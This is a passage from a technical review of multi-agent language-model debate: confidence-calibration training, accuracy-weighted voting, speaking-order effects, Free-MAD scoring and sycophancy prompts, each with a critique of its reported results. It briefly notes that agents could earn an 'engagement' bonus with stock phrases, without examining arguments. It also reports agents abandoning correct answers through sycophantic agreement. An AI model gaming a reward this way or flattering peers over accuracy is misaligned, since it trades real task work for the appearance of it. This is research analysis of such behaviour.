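where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w$ is the stated confidence converted to a number between 0 and 1. A model maximises this reward by reporting its true chance of being right. If it is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 earns −0.61 on average, while stating 0.9 earns −0.76 and stating 0.5 earns −0.69. It can earn more by recognising which of its answers are doubtful and lowering its confidence only on those.

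Zhu and colleagues first drew questions evenly from their training data, but the model answered so many correctly with a confidence of 10 that its responses all earned nearly the same reward, which gave it little to learn from. They then switched to questions that the model got right about half the time.

In the revision stage, the reward for a correct answer has a weight of 10, the confidence reward a weight of 3, and a bonus for "engagement" a weight of 5. Without the bonus, agents learned to ignore their peers and print only a final answer. But the bonus rewards phrases such as "I agree", "but I think" and "skeptical", so an agent can earn it without examining anyone's argument.

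Training made confidence more informative. One measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Source of the confidence score | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.576 | 0.644 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.754 | 0.763 |
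| Agreement among repeated samples | 0.855 | 0.852 |

Stated confidence after training gives the theorem's assumption some support, at least for answers given before debate. But the theorem requires confidence to stay correlated with correctness in every round, including after agents have read the same reasoning and perhaps become confident together. The table also shows that agreement among samples, the information a majority vote uses, still predicts correctness better than trained confidence does, although stated confidence requires only one response.

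### Choosing more varied opening answers

The second change needs no training. The model gives ten opening answers, and the system selects five that include as many distinct answers as possible. Zhu and colleagues had tried making the model's output more random by raising the sampling temperature, but Qwen often gave the same answer in a different language, such as Chinese or Korean.

The selection raised the average number of distinct answers among Qwen's five from 1.45 to 1.61. The share of questions with at least one right opening answer rose from 79.2% to 91.0%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because they imply that almost three-quarters of the extra answers were right, even though five ordinary samples had missed them. The two averages may weight the datasets differently.

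Selecting for variety can also throw away useful information. Suppose six of the ten answers are right and the other four are wrong in different ways. A vote among the ten would pick the right answer by a wide margin. The selection keeps one copy of each answer, so only one of the five agents starts with the right answer. In the counting model, this would make the debate worse. Zhu and colleagues prove that a varied start helps, but they assume that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers rises. In their data, models give more varied answers on datasets where they are less accurate.

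They also cite as support a correlation between variety and the gain from plain debate. With 26,624 questions, the correlation is statistically significant, but it is only 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama, so variety accounts for less than 1% of the variation in gains.

### Results against a majority vote

The experiments use five agents and five rounds, counting the opening answers as the first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Training did not use GPQA or ARC-Challenge (school science).

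| Model | Test | Vote | Plain debate | Varied start | Trained confidence | Both changes | Both, compared with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | GSM8K | 90.8 | 84.7 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 93.2 | +2.4 |
| Qwen | CommonsenseQA | 80.8 | 72.7 | 83.6 | 81.0 | 82.8 | +2.0 |
| Qwen | HellaSwag | 76.2 | 69.8 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 78.1 | +1.9 |
| Qwen | MMLU | 76.4 | 72.7 | 74.3 | 76.9 | 76.9 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | GPQA | 33.5 | 33.9 | 33.4 | 35.0 | 36.1 | +2.6 |
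| Qwen | ARC-Challenge | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 89.0 | +1.0 |
| Llama | GSM8K | 87.0 | 85.0 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 89.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama | CommonsenseQA | 71.8 | 68.8 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 | +3.4 |
| Llama | HellaSwag | 68.6 | 66.7 | 70.1 | 68.5 | 68.8 | +0.2 |
| Llama | MMLU | 71.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 71.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | GPQA | 29.0 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 35.2 | 35.2 | +6.2 |
| Llama | ARC-Challenge | 83.2 | 80.2 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 85.4 | +2.2 |

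Debate with trained confidence scored higher than plain debate in all twelve comparisons, by 4.7 points on average. The improvement extended to the two tests outside the training data.

Zhu and colleagues also claim that their methods "consistently outperform" a majority vote. The combined system leads in all twelve rows, by about two points on average, but three of its leads are half a point or less. Trained confidence alone averages 1.9 points above the vote, though it falls just short once and leads by less than a point in four other rows. The varied start alone scores below the vote in four rows. Its largest losses, 2.1 and 2.4 points, are on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain them. Adding the varied start to trained confidence gains only 0.2 points on average.

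The vote counts only five answers, while the combined system generates 30 responses (ten opening answers, then four rounds of five revisions). Zhu and colleagues don't report a vote among 30 samples, or even among the ten opening answers. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, extra samples improved the vote considerably. Choi and colleagues prove that a vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided that the right answer is the most likely one. The combined system's two-point lead could therefore disappear if the vote were given equal compute.

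Zhu and colleagues also report no vote among answers from the trained model. On hard questions, the confidence training raised each model's accuracy by about one point, which they cite as evidence that the training added no new knowledge. But one point is half the combined system's average lead, and the revision training may have improved the models further.

A better controlled comparison supports the confidence reward itself. Zhu and colleagues trained another version of each model to find the best answer among its peers' responses, without rewarding calibrated confidence. When both versions used the varied start, the one with the confidence reward did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 1.4 points on average. They also claim that trained confidence wins on every dataset even without the varied start, but their results contradict this in three of the twelve comparisons.

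These results may not carry over to stronger models. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested three GPT-5.5 agents that debated whether a claim followed from a fixed set of evidence. Debate helped in some cases and failed in others. The agents had no special confidence training, so the study can't show whether such training would help a model of that strength.

### Whether trained agents use one another's confidence

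Zhu and colleagues isolated the revision step by giving the trained agents the opening answers from a plain debate. Starting from these answers, the trained Qwen agents corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones than the untrained agents had, so better opening answers can't explain the whole improvement. But the test doesn't show what the agents responded to. They may have become better at judging arguments, or at solving the question on a second attempt. Like Lin and Hooi, Zhu and colleagues didn't shuffle the confidence scores to see whether the agents used them, and they report no test in which the trained model revises alone.

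The one debate it prints in detail doesn't look like confidence weighting. The question was which phase the Moon must be in if it sets at noon, and the right answer is third quarter. Two agents said waning crescent, with confidences of 2 and 3, two said full moon, each with a confidence of 3, and one said third quarter, with a confidence of 2. The confidences total 6 for full moon, 5 for waning crescent and 2 for third quarter. Yet one of the agents that had said full moon switched to third quarter, with a confidence of 8. It explained that the reasoning of the agent that had said third quarter was "particularly strong" and didn't mention anyone's confidence.

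## Weighting agents by their past accuracy

A designer can weight each agent's vote by how often the agent has been right on earlier questions, rather than by its stated confidence. A weighted vote also works when agents don't defer to a named expert, as Pappu and colleagues' teams often didn't. The mathematics is simple, but it assumes that agents' mistakes are independent, and language models often make the same mistakes.

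### The log-odds rule

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered a group that chooses between two options and whose members differ in ability. Suppose that member $i$ is right with a known probability $p_i$, that members err independently, and that each option is equally likely to be correct. The rule that is right most often is then the same as for accurate stated confidences, a vote weighted by log-odds, with each member's accuracy in place of its confidence:

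$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

A member that is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite option.

Take three agents with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6:

| Agents that are right | Probability (%) | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 32.4 | Right | Right |
| The strong agent and one weak agent | 43.2 | Right | Right |
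| The strong agent only | 14.4 | Wrong | Right |
| Both weak agents only | 3.6 | Right | Wrong |
| One weak agent only, or none | 6.4 | Wrong | Wrong |

The majority vote is right 79.2% of the time and the weighted vote 90%. The strong agent has a weight of 2.20 and each weak agent 0.41, so the weighted vote always gives the strong agent's answer. At least six agents with an accuracy of 0.6 would have to agree on a different answer to outvote it.

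The weighted vote therefore does no better here than the strong agent alone. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that with two agents, the rule just follows the stronger one. With three agents and two options, any positive weights give either the majority's answer or that of the agent with the largest weight, unless there is a tie. Weighting can beat both a majority vote and the best agent only in larger teams. If one agent has an accuracy of 0.9 and four have 0.7, a majority vote is right 89.0% of the time, the best agent 90.0% and the log-odds vote 91.7%.

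A designer also has to estimate the agents' accuracies, and *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies what happens when there are few past answers to estimate them from. The obvious estimate, the share of past questions an agent got right, can then give an agent infinite weight. For example, an agent with a true accuracy of 60% answers three out of three questions correctly about 22% of the time, which makes its estimated accuracy 100%.

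Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight for short records, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight can't become infinite, but it undervalues outstanding agents. Five agents with 60% accuracy could outvote one with 99%, while the log-odds rule would require twelve. A Bayesian version starts from a prior belief about each agent's accuracy. If every accuracy is equally likely beforehand, an agent that gets three out of three answers right has an estimated accuracy of 80%.

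### Agents that share errors

Suppose a team has one agent with 80% accuracy and three with 70%. If they make errors independently, the log-odds vote is right 84.7% of the time. If the three weaker agents are instead copies of one model and always give the same answer, their combined weight of 2.54 exceeds the strong agent's 1.39, so the group always gives their answer. The group is then right only 70% of the time, compared with 80% for the strong agent alone.

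The agents' individual records don't show this problem, because each copy still has an accuracy of 70%. Adding more copies doesn't help either, because, as *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* points out, a group whose members all vote alike is only as accurate as one member. In *The significance of independent decisions*, Nitzan and Paroush went on to study members whose decisions depend on one another. In the example, the best solution is to count the three copies as one vote. Real models share only some of their errors, so a designer would need to know how often each pair of agents is wrong together. Estimating this takes more data than estimating each agent's accuracy.

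### Remember and Reweight

*Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes R²-MAD, a debate system that looks up how each agent did in similar past debates. The agents are three copies of one model with different personas.

1. Before the test, the agents debate training questions for three rounds. Each agent's memory stores the answers from every round after the first, and whether they were right.
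2. During a new debate, the system retrieves past cases that resemble the current one. If most agents agree, it puts more emphasis on variety, so that cases in which a similar majority was wrong can appear.
3. The system uses these cases to estimate each peer's reliability and labels the peer's response "high confidence", "low confidence" or not at all.
4. The agents read the retrieved cases and the labelled responses, then revise. An ordinary majority vote decides the final answer.

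The reliability estimate for peer $j$ is

$$c_j = \frac{\sum_k s_{jk}\,z_{jk}}{\sum_k s_{jk}},$$

where $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between the peer's current response and its response in past case $k$, and $z_{jk}$ is 1 if that response was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the three retrieved cases have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the peer was right in the first and third. Then $c_j = 1.4/2.2 = 0.64$. This is above the upper threshold of 0.55, so the peer's response gets the "high confidence" label. A score below 0.45 would get the "low confidence" label.

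The estimate of a peer's record is skewed, because retrieval favors cases in which the agent doing the lookup was itself right in the end. Since the agents are copies of one model, their records probably reflect which kinds of question the model can answer more than which agent is the expert.

Jin and colleagues tested the system on the hardest problems in MATH-500, economics and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The table gives the average accuracy over the four tests, in percent.

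| Model | One answer | Vote among nine samples | Plain debate | R²-MAD without labels | R²-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 59.3 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2 | 70.6 | 77.1 | 76.8 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.0 | 50.5 |

(The paper prints 47.9 for Gemma without labels, but the four scores behind that figure average 49.0.)

R²-MAD beat the vote for all three models when both used the same number of responses, a condition few other debate papers match. The large gain for Qwen3-8B comes almost entirely from plain debate, which was already 6.5 points ahead of the vote. The labels added 1.2 to 2.2 points. Because the four tests have only 753 questions combined, a gain of that size could be noise for any one model, but it appeared for all three. Including the summaries it writes of each round, R²-MAD also used more tokens than the vote for Qwen2.5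 and Gemma.

On questions where most agents started wrong, the labels also reduced the rate of harmful flips (from a correct answer to a wrong one) in nine of twelve combinations of model and test, and raised the rate of helpful flips (from wrong to correct) in nine. With Qwen2.5 on engineering questions, the share of correct agents that switched to a wrong answer fell from 41.0% to 25.5%.

R²-MAD seems to benefit from retrieving relevant past cases. On economics and TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 and Gemma averaged 66.3% with the full system but 63.5% when it retrieved cases at random, barely above plain debate's 63.0%. A single agent that read similar cases from the same memory scored 62.0%. Jin and colleagues report no results for a vote among several such agents, so some of R²-MAD's lead over the vote may come from the solved examples rather than the debate.

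Building the memory requires knowing whether each past answer was right, and the memory doesn't grow during use. For three of the four tests, it was drawn from a random sample of the same questions, which is close to an ideal record. For MATH-500, it was drawn from easier problems, and with Qwen2.5 and Gemma, R²-MAD only equalled the vote on that test. Jin and colleagues attribute the weaker mathematics results to the long derivations, but the mismatch in difficulty may also have contributed. They warn that the memory may become less useful on unfamiliar tasks, and that one full of mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus.

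### Roundtable Policy

Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Roundtable Policy*, keep a simpler record and have the agents skip the debate. Nine different models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, answer separately. A committee of language models grades each answer from −100 to 100 and states how uncertain the grade is. The system keeps a running average for every model in every subject:

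$$\bar{s}_j = \Big(1-\frac{1}{j}\Big)\bar{s}_{j-1} + \frac{1}{j}s_j,$$

where $s_j$ is the grade in round $j$. On a new question, another model reads all the answers alongside their models' average grades and writes a combined answer. For a question about crystal formation, for example, it saw a past average of 85.9 for GPT-4o, 72.1 for Llama and 67.3 for Gemini. No formula turns these averages into weights, so the combining model decides how much each one matters.

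ScienceEval consists of questions in nine areas of science and mathematics, and ScienceNarrative consists of prompts for short research proposals. The table gives average grades, not percentages of correct answers. Mixture-of-Agents also has models combine one another's answers, but it doesn't track the models' accuracy.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Majority vote | Plain debate | Mixture-of-Agents | Roundtable Policy |
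|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceEval | 80.0 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| ScienceNarrative | 85.3 | 83.5 | 85.7 | 89.2 | 90.6 |

Yao and colleagues report that Roundtable Policy scores 13.0% higher on ScienceEval than the average single model, but it leads GPT-4o, the best single model, by 2.9 points and the majority vote by 5.9. Mixture-of-Agents did about as well without any record of past accuracy, so much of the gain may come from having a model write a new answer based on all the others. The record's main benefit could be to save computation, since Roundtable Policy used about a third as many tokens as Mixture-of-Agents.

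Language models graded both the agents' past work and the final answers, so the system might have learned to produce answers that those models score highly, even if they aren't better. Yao and colleagues checked this with four other grading models, and Roundtable Policy still came first or second among the four combination methods compared. But the graders agreed only weakly on the research proposals, so the ScienceNarrative scores are less reliable.

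With a record of only one round of grading, the combined answers were worse than those of the average single model. This suggests that the combining model uses the record, since a poor one led to worse answers. Results improved as the record grew, up to the longest one tested.

Roundtable Policy scored 47.6 in biology, below eight of the nine single models. Yao and colleagues give two explanations in different parts of the paper: substantial disagreement among the models and errors that the models share. Shared errors can't be the whole explanation, because Mixture-of-Agents scored 53.5 on the same task, higher than any single model. But the differences are small compared with the graders' stated uncertainty. The system would also have to grade a new set of answers before it could weight agents in a subject its record doesn't cover, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's reliability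 may change as tasks change.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Agents' accuracy can also be estimated from how often they agree with one another. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and researchers use it to combine labels from crowds of human workers whose reliability they don't know. It works like this:

1. Treat the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct.
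2. For each agent, calculate how often it gives each answer when a particular option is provisionally correct. This is the agent's error table.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate how likely each option is to be right on each question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, replacing the provisional answers with these probabilities, until the numbers settle.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If agent $j$ answers $a_j$, the probability that option $\alpha$ is right is

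$$P(\alpha \mid a_1,\dots,a_N) \propto \zeta_\alpha \prod_{j=1}^{N} p^{\,j}_{\alpha a_j},$$

where $\zeta_\alpha$ is how often $\alpha$ is the right option overall and $p^{\,j}_{\alpha\beta}$ is the probability that agent $j$ answers $\beta$ when $\alpha$ is right. With two equally common options and agents that err equally often on both, this is the log-odds rule.

The method can identify the best of three agents with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 without using any known correct answers. The strong agent agrees with each weak agent on 58% of questions, while the weak agents agree with each other on only 52%. At first, the method estimates accuracy from how often each agent matches the majority, which is 82% for the strong agent and 76% for each weak one. When the two weak agents oppose the strong one, the method therefore gives the strong agent's answer a probability of only 31%. But each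 pass lowers the weak agents' estimated accuracy, and on the sixth pass the method gives the strong agent's answer the higher probability. With enough questions, the estimates approach the true accuracies.

This works only if the agents err independently. If the two weak agents are copies that always agree, they form the majority on every question, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100% and the strong agent's at 58%. Discussion can have a similar effect, because agents that conform to one another agree more often and so look more reliable.

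*WISE* (Cherian, Lohit and Peng, 2026) adapts the method to debates about problems that include images. "Solvers" propose answers, and "reflectors" criticise each one and rate it 0 (wrong), 1 (unsure) or 2 (right). An "orchestrator" turns the criticism into questions for the next round, and the debate lasts up to four rounds. The system estimates error tables for the solvers' answers and the reflectors' ratings together, then adds up the corrected ratings for each answer. Later rounds get more weight (1:2:3 in a three-round debate).

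SMART-840 contains 840 problems from children's mathematics competitions, and VisualPuzzles contains 1,168 visual reasoning problems. The four score columns show the percentage of correct answers. All three aggregation rules combine answers from WISE debates.

| Test | Solvers | Best solver alone | Majority vote | Original Dawid–Skene | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-840 | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 3 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 65.3 | 68.1 |
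| SMART-840 | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.6 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 62.3 |
| SMART-840 | GPT-4o, Qwen-VL | 42.4 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 51.1 |
| SMART-840 | GPT-4o | 42.4 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 48.2 |
| SMART-840 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0 | 75.4 | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| VisualPuzzles | o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemma 3 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 59.8 |

WISE beat a majority vote in every row, by 2.2 points on average, and beat the best solver by 1.7 to 8.7 points. Most of its lead over the best solver remained when a majority vote replaced the weights, so that part came from the debate. In the first row, WISE also beat a vote among eight GPT-4.1 samples, which scored 63.2%, but each round of the WISE debate produced three solutions and nine ratings.

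The original Dawid–Skene method was no better than a majority vote on average, and it did worst with the two strongest models. Shared errors may be one reason. Cherian and colleagues treat the same agent in different rounds as separate annotators with independent errors, but an agent often repeats a mistake when it revises its own answer. WISE makes the same assumption, but it also uses the reflectors' judgements of the solutions.

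WISE doesn't need to be given the correct answers, but it needs a batch of questions that the same agents have answered. With five options, each solver's error table has 25 entries for every round, so a small batch would leave many entries with little data. Cherian and colleagues estimated the tables on part of each dataset and applied them to the whole dataset, which doesn't test how well the tables work on another subject. A designer could estimate them again for a new subject without grading the answers. Cherian and colleagues report no result for either Dawid–Skene method on chart questions with free-form answers, which have no fixed set of options.

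### Influence from speaking order

Some agents have more influence for reasons unrelated to their ability. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, had ten agents answer alone and then revise once after reading one another's responses. They varied only the order of the agents. One arrangement used the answer key to put agents with correct answers last. Another, which needs no answer key, put the agent whose answer had the most support last. These are the percentages of correct answers on logical deduction problems and on a test of recognising geometric shapes:

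| Model | Test | Fixed order | Correct answers last | Most shared answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Logic | 41.2 | 64.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Shapes | 25.2 | 48.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Logic | 70.4 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shapes | 64.8 | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Logic | 87.2 | 90.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Shapes | 72.2 | 76.0 | 73.2 |

Moving the correct answers to the end raised the smallest model's accuracy by almost 23 points, but GPT-4o-mini's by only three or four. Wrong answers were also more persuasive when they came later. Zhang and colleagues showed Qwen models up to 40 correct and 40 incorrect responses to each of three questions, and the models tended to favor whichever answer came later. About 20 late responses could change the outcome half the time, even when 40 earlier ones supported the opposite answer.

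Putting the most common answer last improved on the fixed order by an average of 2.3 points across nine models and three tests. But it gives extra influence to the answer that already has the most support, so it would probably also strengthen a wrong majority. Experiments on competence weights should also shuffle the order for every question, because if the strongest model's response always comes last, its position may account for some of the influence that a designer attributes to its weight or label.

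## Discouraging agreement: Free-MAD and debaters prompted to disagree

Putting the most common answer last gives the majority even more influence. Cui, Fu and colleagues tried to reduce this influence in *FREE-MAD* (2025) and in a conference paper on the same system, *Free-MAD* (2026). They added a prompt to plain debate telling agents not to follow the majority, and replaced the final vote with a score based on every answer given during the debate. Most of the reported gain comes from the score. The prompt did little by itself, and other attempts to make debaters more contrary through prompting have had similarly small effects.

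### How Free-MAD works

Free-MAD follows the steps of plain debate but in principle needs only one exchange. The revision prompt warns that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers, and it sets out a procedure:

1. List the steps of your own reasoning and your conclusion.
2. Identify which agents reasoned correctly and which made errors, and describe each error specifically.
3. Check whether you made similar mistakes.
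4. Decide whether to change your answer, and justify the decision.

The prompt forbids an agent from citing the majority's opinion as a reason for changing its answer. If the agent can't tell for certain whether the others are right, it must keep its own answer. The prompt therefore combines a warning, instructions for checking and a bias towards keeping one's answer, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

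The scoring rule adds and subtracts points as the debate goes on. In the table, $k$ is the number of exchanges so far.

| What an agent does | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Gives an opening answer | +20 for that answer |
| Keeps its answer after exchange $k$ | +20/(k+1) for that answer |
| Changes its answer after exchange $k$ | −25/(k+1) for the old answer, +30/(k+1) for the new one |

The answer with the highest total wins, and a random draw settles ties. Cui and colleagues reason that agents will change their answers only when they find a real error, so the answer an agent drops is probably wrong and the one it adopts is probably right. They give later exchanges less weight because the risk of conformity grows as agents read more.

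Suppose five agents debate the opening arithmetic question, whose correct answer is 246. Four begin with 246, but two of those then accept the fifth agent's wrong answer of 15,228.

| Agent | Opening answer | Revised answer | Points for 246 | Points for 15,228 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 246 | 246 | 20 + 10 = 30 | – |
| B | 246 | 246 | 20 + 10 = 30 | – |
| C | 246 | 15,228 | 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 | 15 |
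| D | 246 | 15,228 | 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 | 15 |
| E | 15,228 | 15,228 | – | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| Total | | | 75 | 60 |

A vote on the revised answers gives 15,228 by three to two, while the score gives 246.

The arithmetic doesn't quite match the rationale. After one exchange, the total for any answer $a$ is

$$S(a) = 7.5\,n_0(a) + 15\,n_1(a) + 7.5\,h(a),$$

where $n_0$ is the number of agents that opened with $a$, $n_1$ the number that gave it after revising, and $h$ the number that gave it both times. An agent that holds an answer throughout contributes 30 points to it, twice as much as an agent that adopts it. So the rule rewards persistence more than it rewards changes of mind. When there are only two answers, it amounts to a vote over both rounds in which a revised answer counts five-thirds as much as an opening one.

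The score can therefore overrule the final majority only if the opening majority was large enough. In the original three-agent version of the example, two agents began with 246 and one of them switched. 246 then has 37.5 points and 15,228 has 45, so Free-MAD picks the wrong answer, although a majority vote on the opening answers would have picked the right one. The rule also scores harmful and helpful flips the same way. If 15,228 were the correct answer in the five-agent debate, the same score would reject a successful correction.

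### The prompt and the score compared

Cui and colleagues tested the prompt and the score separately and together. Free-MAD-N uses both, while Free-MAD-C uses the score with the ordinary debate prompt. These are average percentages of correct answers:

| Prompt | How the group decides | One exchange | Two exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Majority vote (plain debate) | 54.1 | 62.7 |
| Against conformity | Majority vote | 55.7 | 62.5 |
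| Ordinary | Score (Free-MAD-C) | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Against conformity | Score (Free-MAD-N) | 64.4 | 70.4 |

The right-hand column covers six tests of 80 questions each. The other column may also include two sets of competition problems, so the two shouldn't be compared.

Replacing the vote with the score raised accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 points. Adding the prompt changed it by −0.2 to +3.0 points. With a majority vote and two exchanges, the prompt raised accuracy by 7.5 points on one set of arithmetic problems but lowered it by five points on both MATH-500 and questions about cryptography. Five points on these tests is only four questions, but the losses fit Cui and colleagues' observation that weaker models can become rigid under the prompt and fail to adopt correct reasoning.

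Part of the score's advantage may come from breaking ties. On these six tests, the teams had four agents, drawn from a weak model (Qwen1.5-7B) and a much stronger one (Qwen2.5-72B), and four agents can easily split two against two. Plain debate then picks an answer arbitrarily, whereas the score depends on how the split arose. For example, if three agents began with one answer and one of them switched to the other, the answer that began with three wins by 67.5 to 45.

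Another part of the gain may come from the opening answers. Cui and colleagues observe that a vote on these answers can beat the result of the debate, and their score gives the opening answers weight that plain debate does not. But they compare Free-MAD only with versions of debate, not with a vote among the opening answers or with Qwen2.5-72B working alone. Their results therefore show only that the score is better than a vote taken after debate, which may be easy to beat.

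In a security test, half the agents were prevented from reading anyone else's responses. Accuracy fell by as much as 20% in the systems that used a majority vote, while Free-MAD's barely changed and sometimes rose slightly. This robustness is useful if an attacker can disrupt communication, but it also suggests that Free-MAD benefits little from what those agents would have read.

### Turning sycophancy up and down

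Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied agreeableness more directly. (They are a different team from the one behind Roundtable Policy.) They define sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task, and they measure it and its effects in three ways:

- The disagreement collapse rate covers questions on which the opening answers differ and at least one is right. It is the share of these on which the group fails to end up unanimously right.
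- The negative agreement rate is meant to capture how often an agent abandons a correct position during a disagreement. It is the closest of the three to a rate of harmful flips, and there is no matching rate for helpful ones.
- For the sycophancy score, GPT-5-mini reads the conversation and rates from 0 to 100 how far an agent echoes the others instead of reasoning independently.

"Collapse" is a misleading name for the first measure, because it includes disagreements that continue. If three agents finish two to one in favor of the right answer, the vote is correct but the debate counts as collapsed.

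The agents' sycophancy scores correlated strongly with how often they abandoned correct answers (r = 0.90 across debates on CommonsenseQA). Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to give up correct answers through superficial agreement. But the scoring instructions for GPT-5-mini count changing a response to match others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy, so an agent that switches more is likely to score higher. Yao and colleagues also did not have agents reconsider alone, which led more than a third of Hao and colleagues' agents to change their answers.

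To control sycophancy, they wrote eight system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The level 1 prompt, the "troublemaker", tells the agent to put accuracy first even if that means disagreeing. The level 8 prompt, the "peacemaker", says that the agent's "primary goal is to please other agents". Nothing in the troublemaker's prompt tells it to oppose anyone, so it is an honest debater rather than a devil's advocate.

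They then tried every combination of levels for two debaters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on CommonsenseQA.

| Pair | Better model alone | Debate, no added prompt | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 85.5 | 83.6 | 82.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B | 85.5 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 82.1 |

Making agents eager to please hurts performance. The two Qwens did worst when both were peacemakers, and the worst combinations were generally highly sycophantic. The evidence that contrary agents help is much weaker. The best combinations beat debate without an added prompt by only 0.3 and 1.1 points. They were the highest scorers among 45 and 81 combinations tested on the same questions, so noise alone could produce gains of this size. Both pairs also scored lower than Qwen working alone. Prompts mattered more on MMLU-Pro, where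 the best combination beat the worst by up to 5.9 points.

Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers, so that some agents defend their positions and others can be persuaded. On CommonsenseQA, a team of two Qwen models and one Llama did best with a mixture. But a team of one Qwen and one Llama did best on the same test when both were troublemakers, so the advice doesn't generalize even across similar teams.

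Adding a third agent raised scores more than any choice of prompts. On CommonsenseQA, adding a third Qwen to the pair of Qwens raised the score from 83.6% to 85.6%, and adding a second Qwen to the mixed pair raised it from 81.0% to 85.9%. Three agents can form a majority and two can't, so we can't tell whether the extra discussion helped without comparing these scores with a vote among three independent answers.

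### Voting or consensus

A system that continues until its agents agree rewards agreement directly, regardless of its prompts. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared such systems with ones that vote. Three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with a different expert persona, spoke in turn. Under the consensus rules, each agent indicated whether it agreed with the previous message, and the debate ended when more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed, depending on the rule. Under the voting rules, the agents voted after the third round and continued only if there was a tie.

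The table averages the three consensus rules and three of the four voting rules. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension, and MuSR consists of long murder mysteries. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, where they are F1 scores.

| Type | Test | One agent, with reasoning | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
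| Knowledge | GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reasoning | SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning | StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Reasoning | MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend voting for reasoning tasks, where it beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points, and consensus for knowledge tasks, where it led by 2.8. The recommendation for reasoning depends on two of the three tests, because voting and consensus did equally well on the third, StrategyQA. On SQuAD, voting did better when the passage contained the answer, and consensus did better when it didn't.

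The MuSR result is also odd. These mysteries normally have two suspects, so guessing would score about 50%, but a single agent scored far below that. Perhaps many responses never clearly named a suspect, and a vote between concrete proposals fixed this. If so, the 26-point lead reflects more usable answers rather than better reasoning.

Voting rules also allowed more discussion, with debates averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4 under consensus rules. The extra discussion probably doesn't explain the advantage of voting, because longer discussion before the vote tended to lower accuracy slightly in a separate test on StrategyQA.

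The fourth voting rule, which is excluded from the averages, let agents approve as many answers as they liked. They often approved all of them, and 59% of debates under this rule ended without a decision.

Kaesberg and colleagues also compared a prompt for disagreement with a change in procedure. Telling agents to assess earlier answers critically and propose new ones raised accuracy on StrategyQA by only 1.1 points. A procedure called Collective Improvement, in which each agent drafts an answer alone and then sees only the previous round's solutions, raised it by 7.4 points. The two methods made the agents' final answers about equally varied in wording, so variety alone can't explain the difference in accuracy. Collective Improvement is close to plain debate as Du and colleagues designed it. The gain came from replacing a running conversation in which later speakers tended to polish the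 first speaker's answer.

### Agreement that hides disagreement

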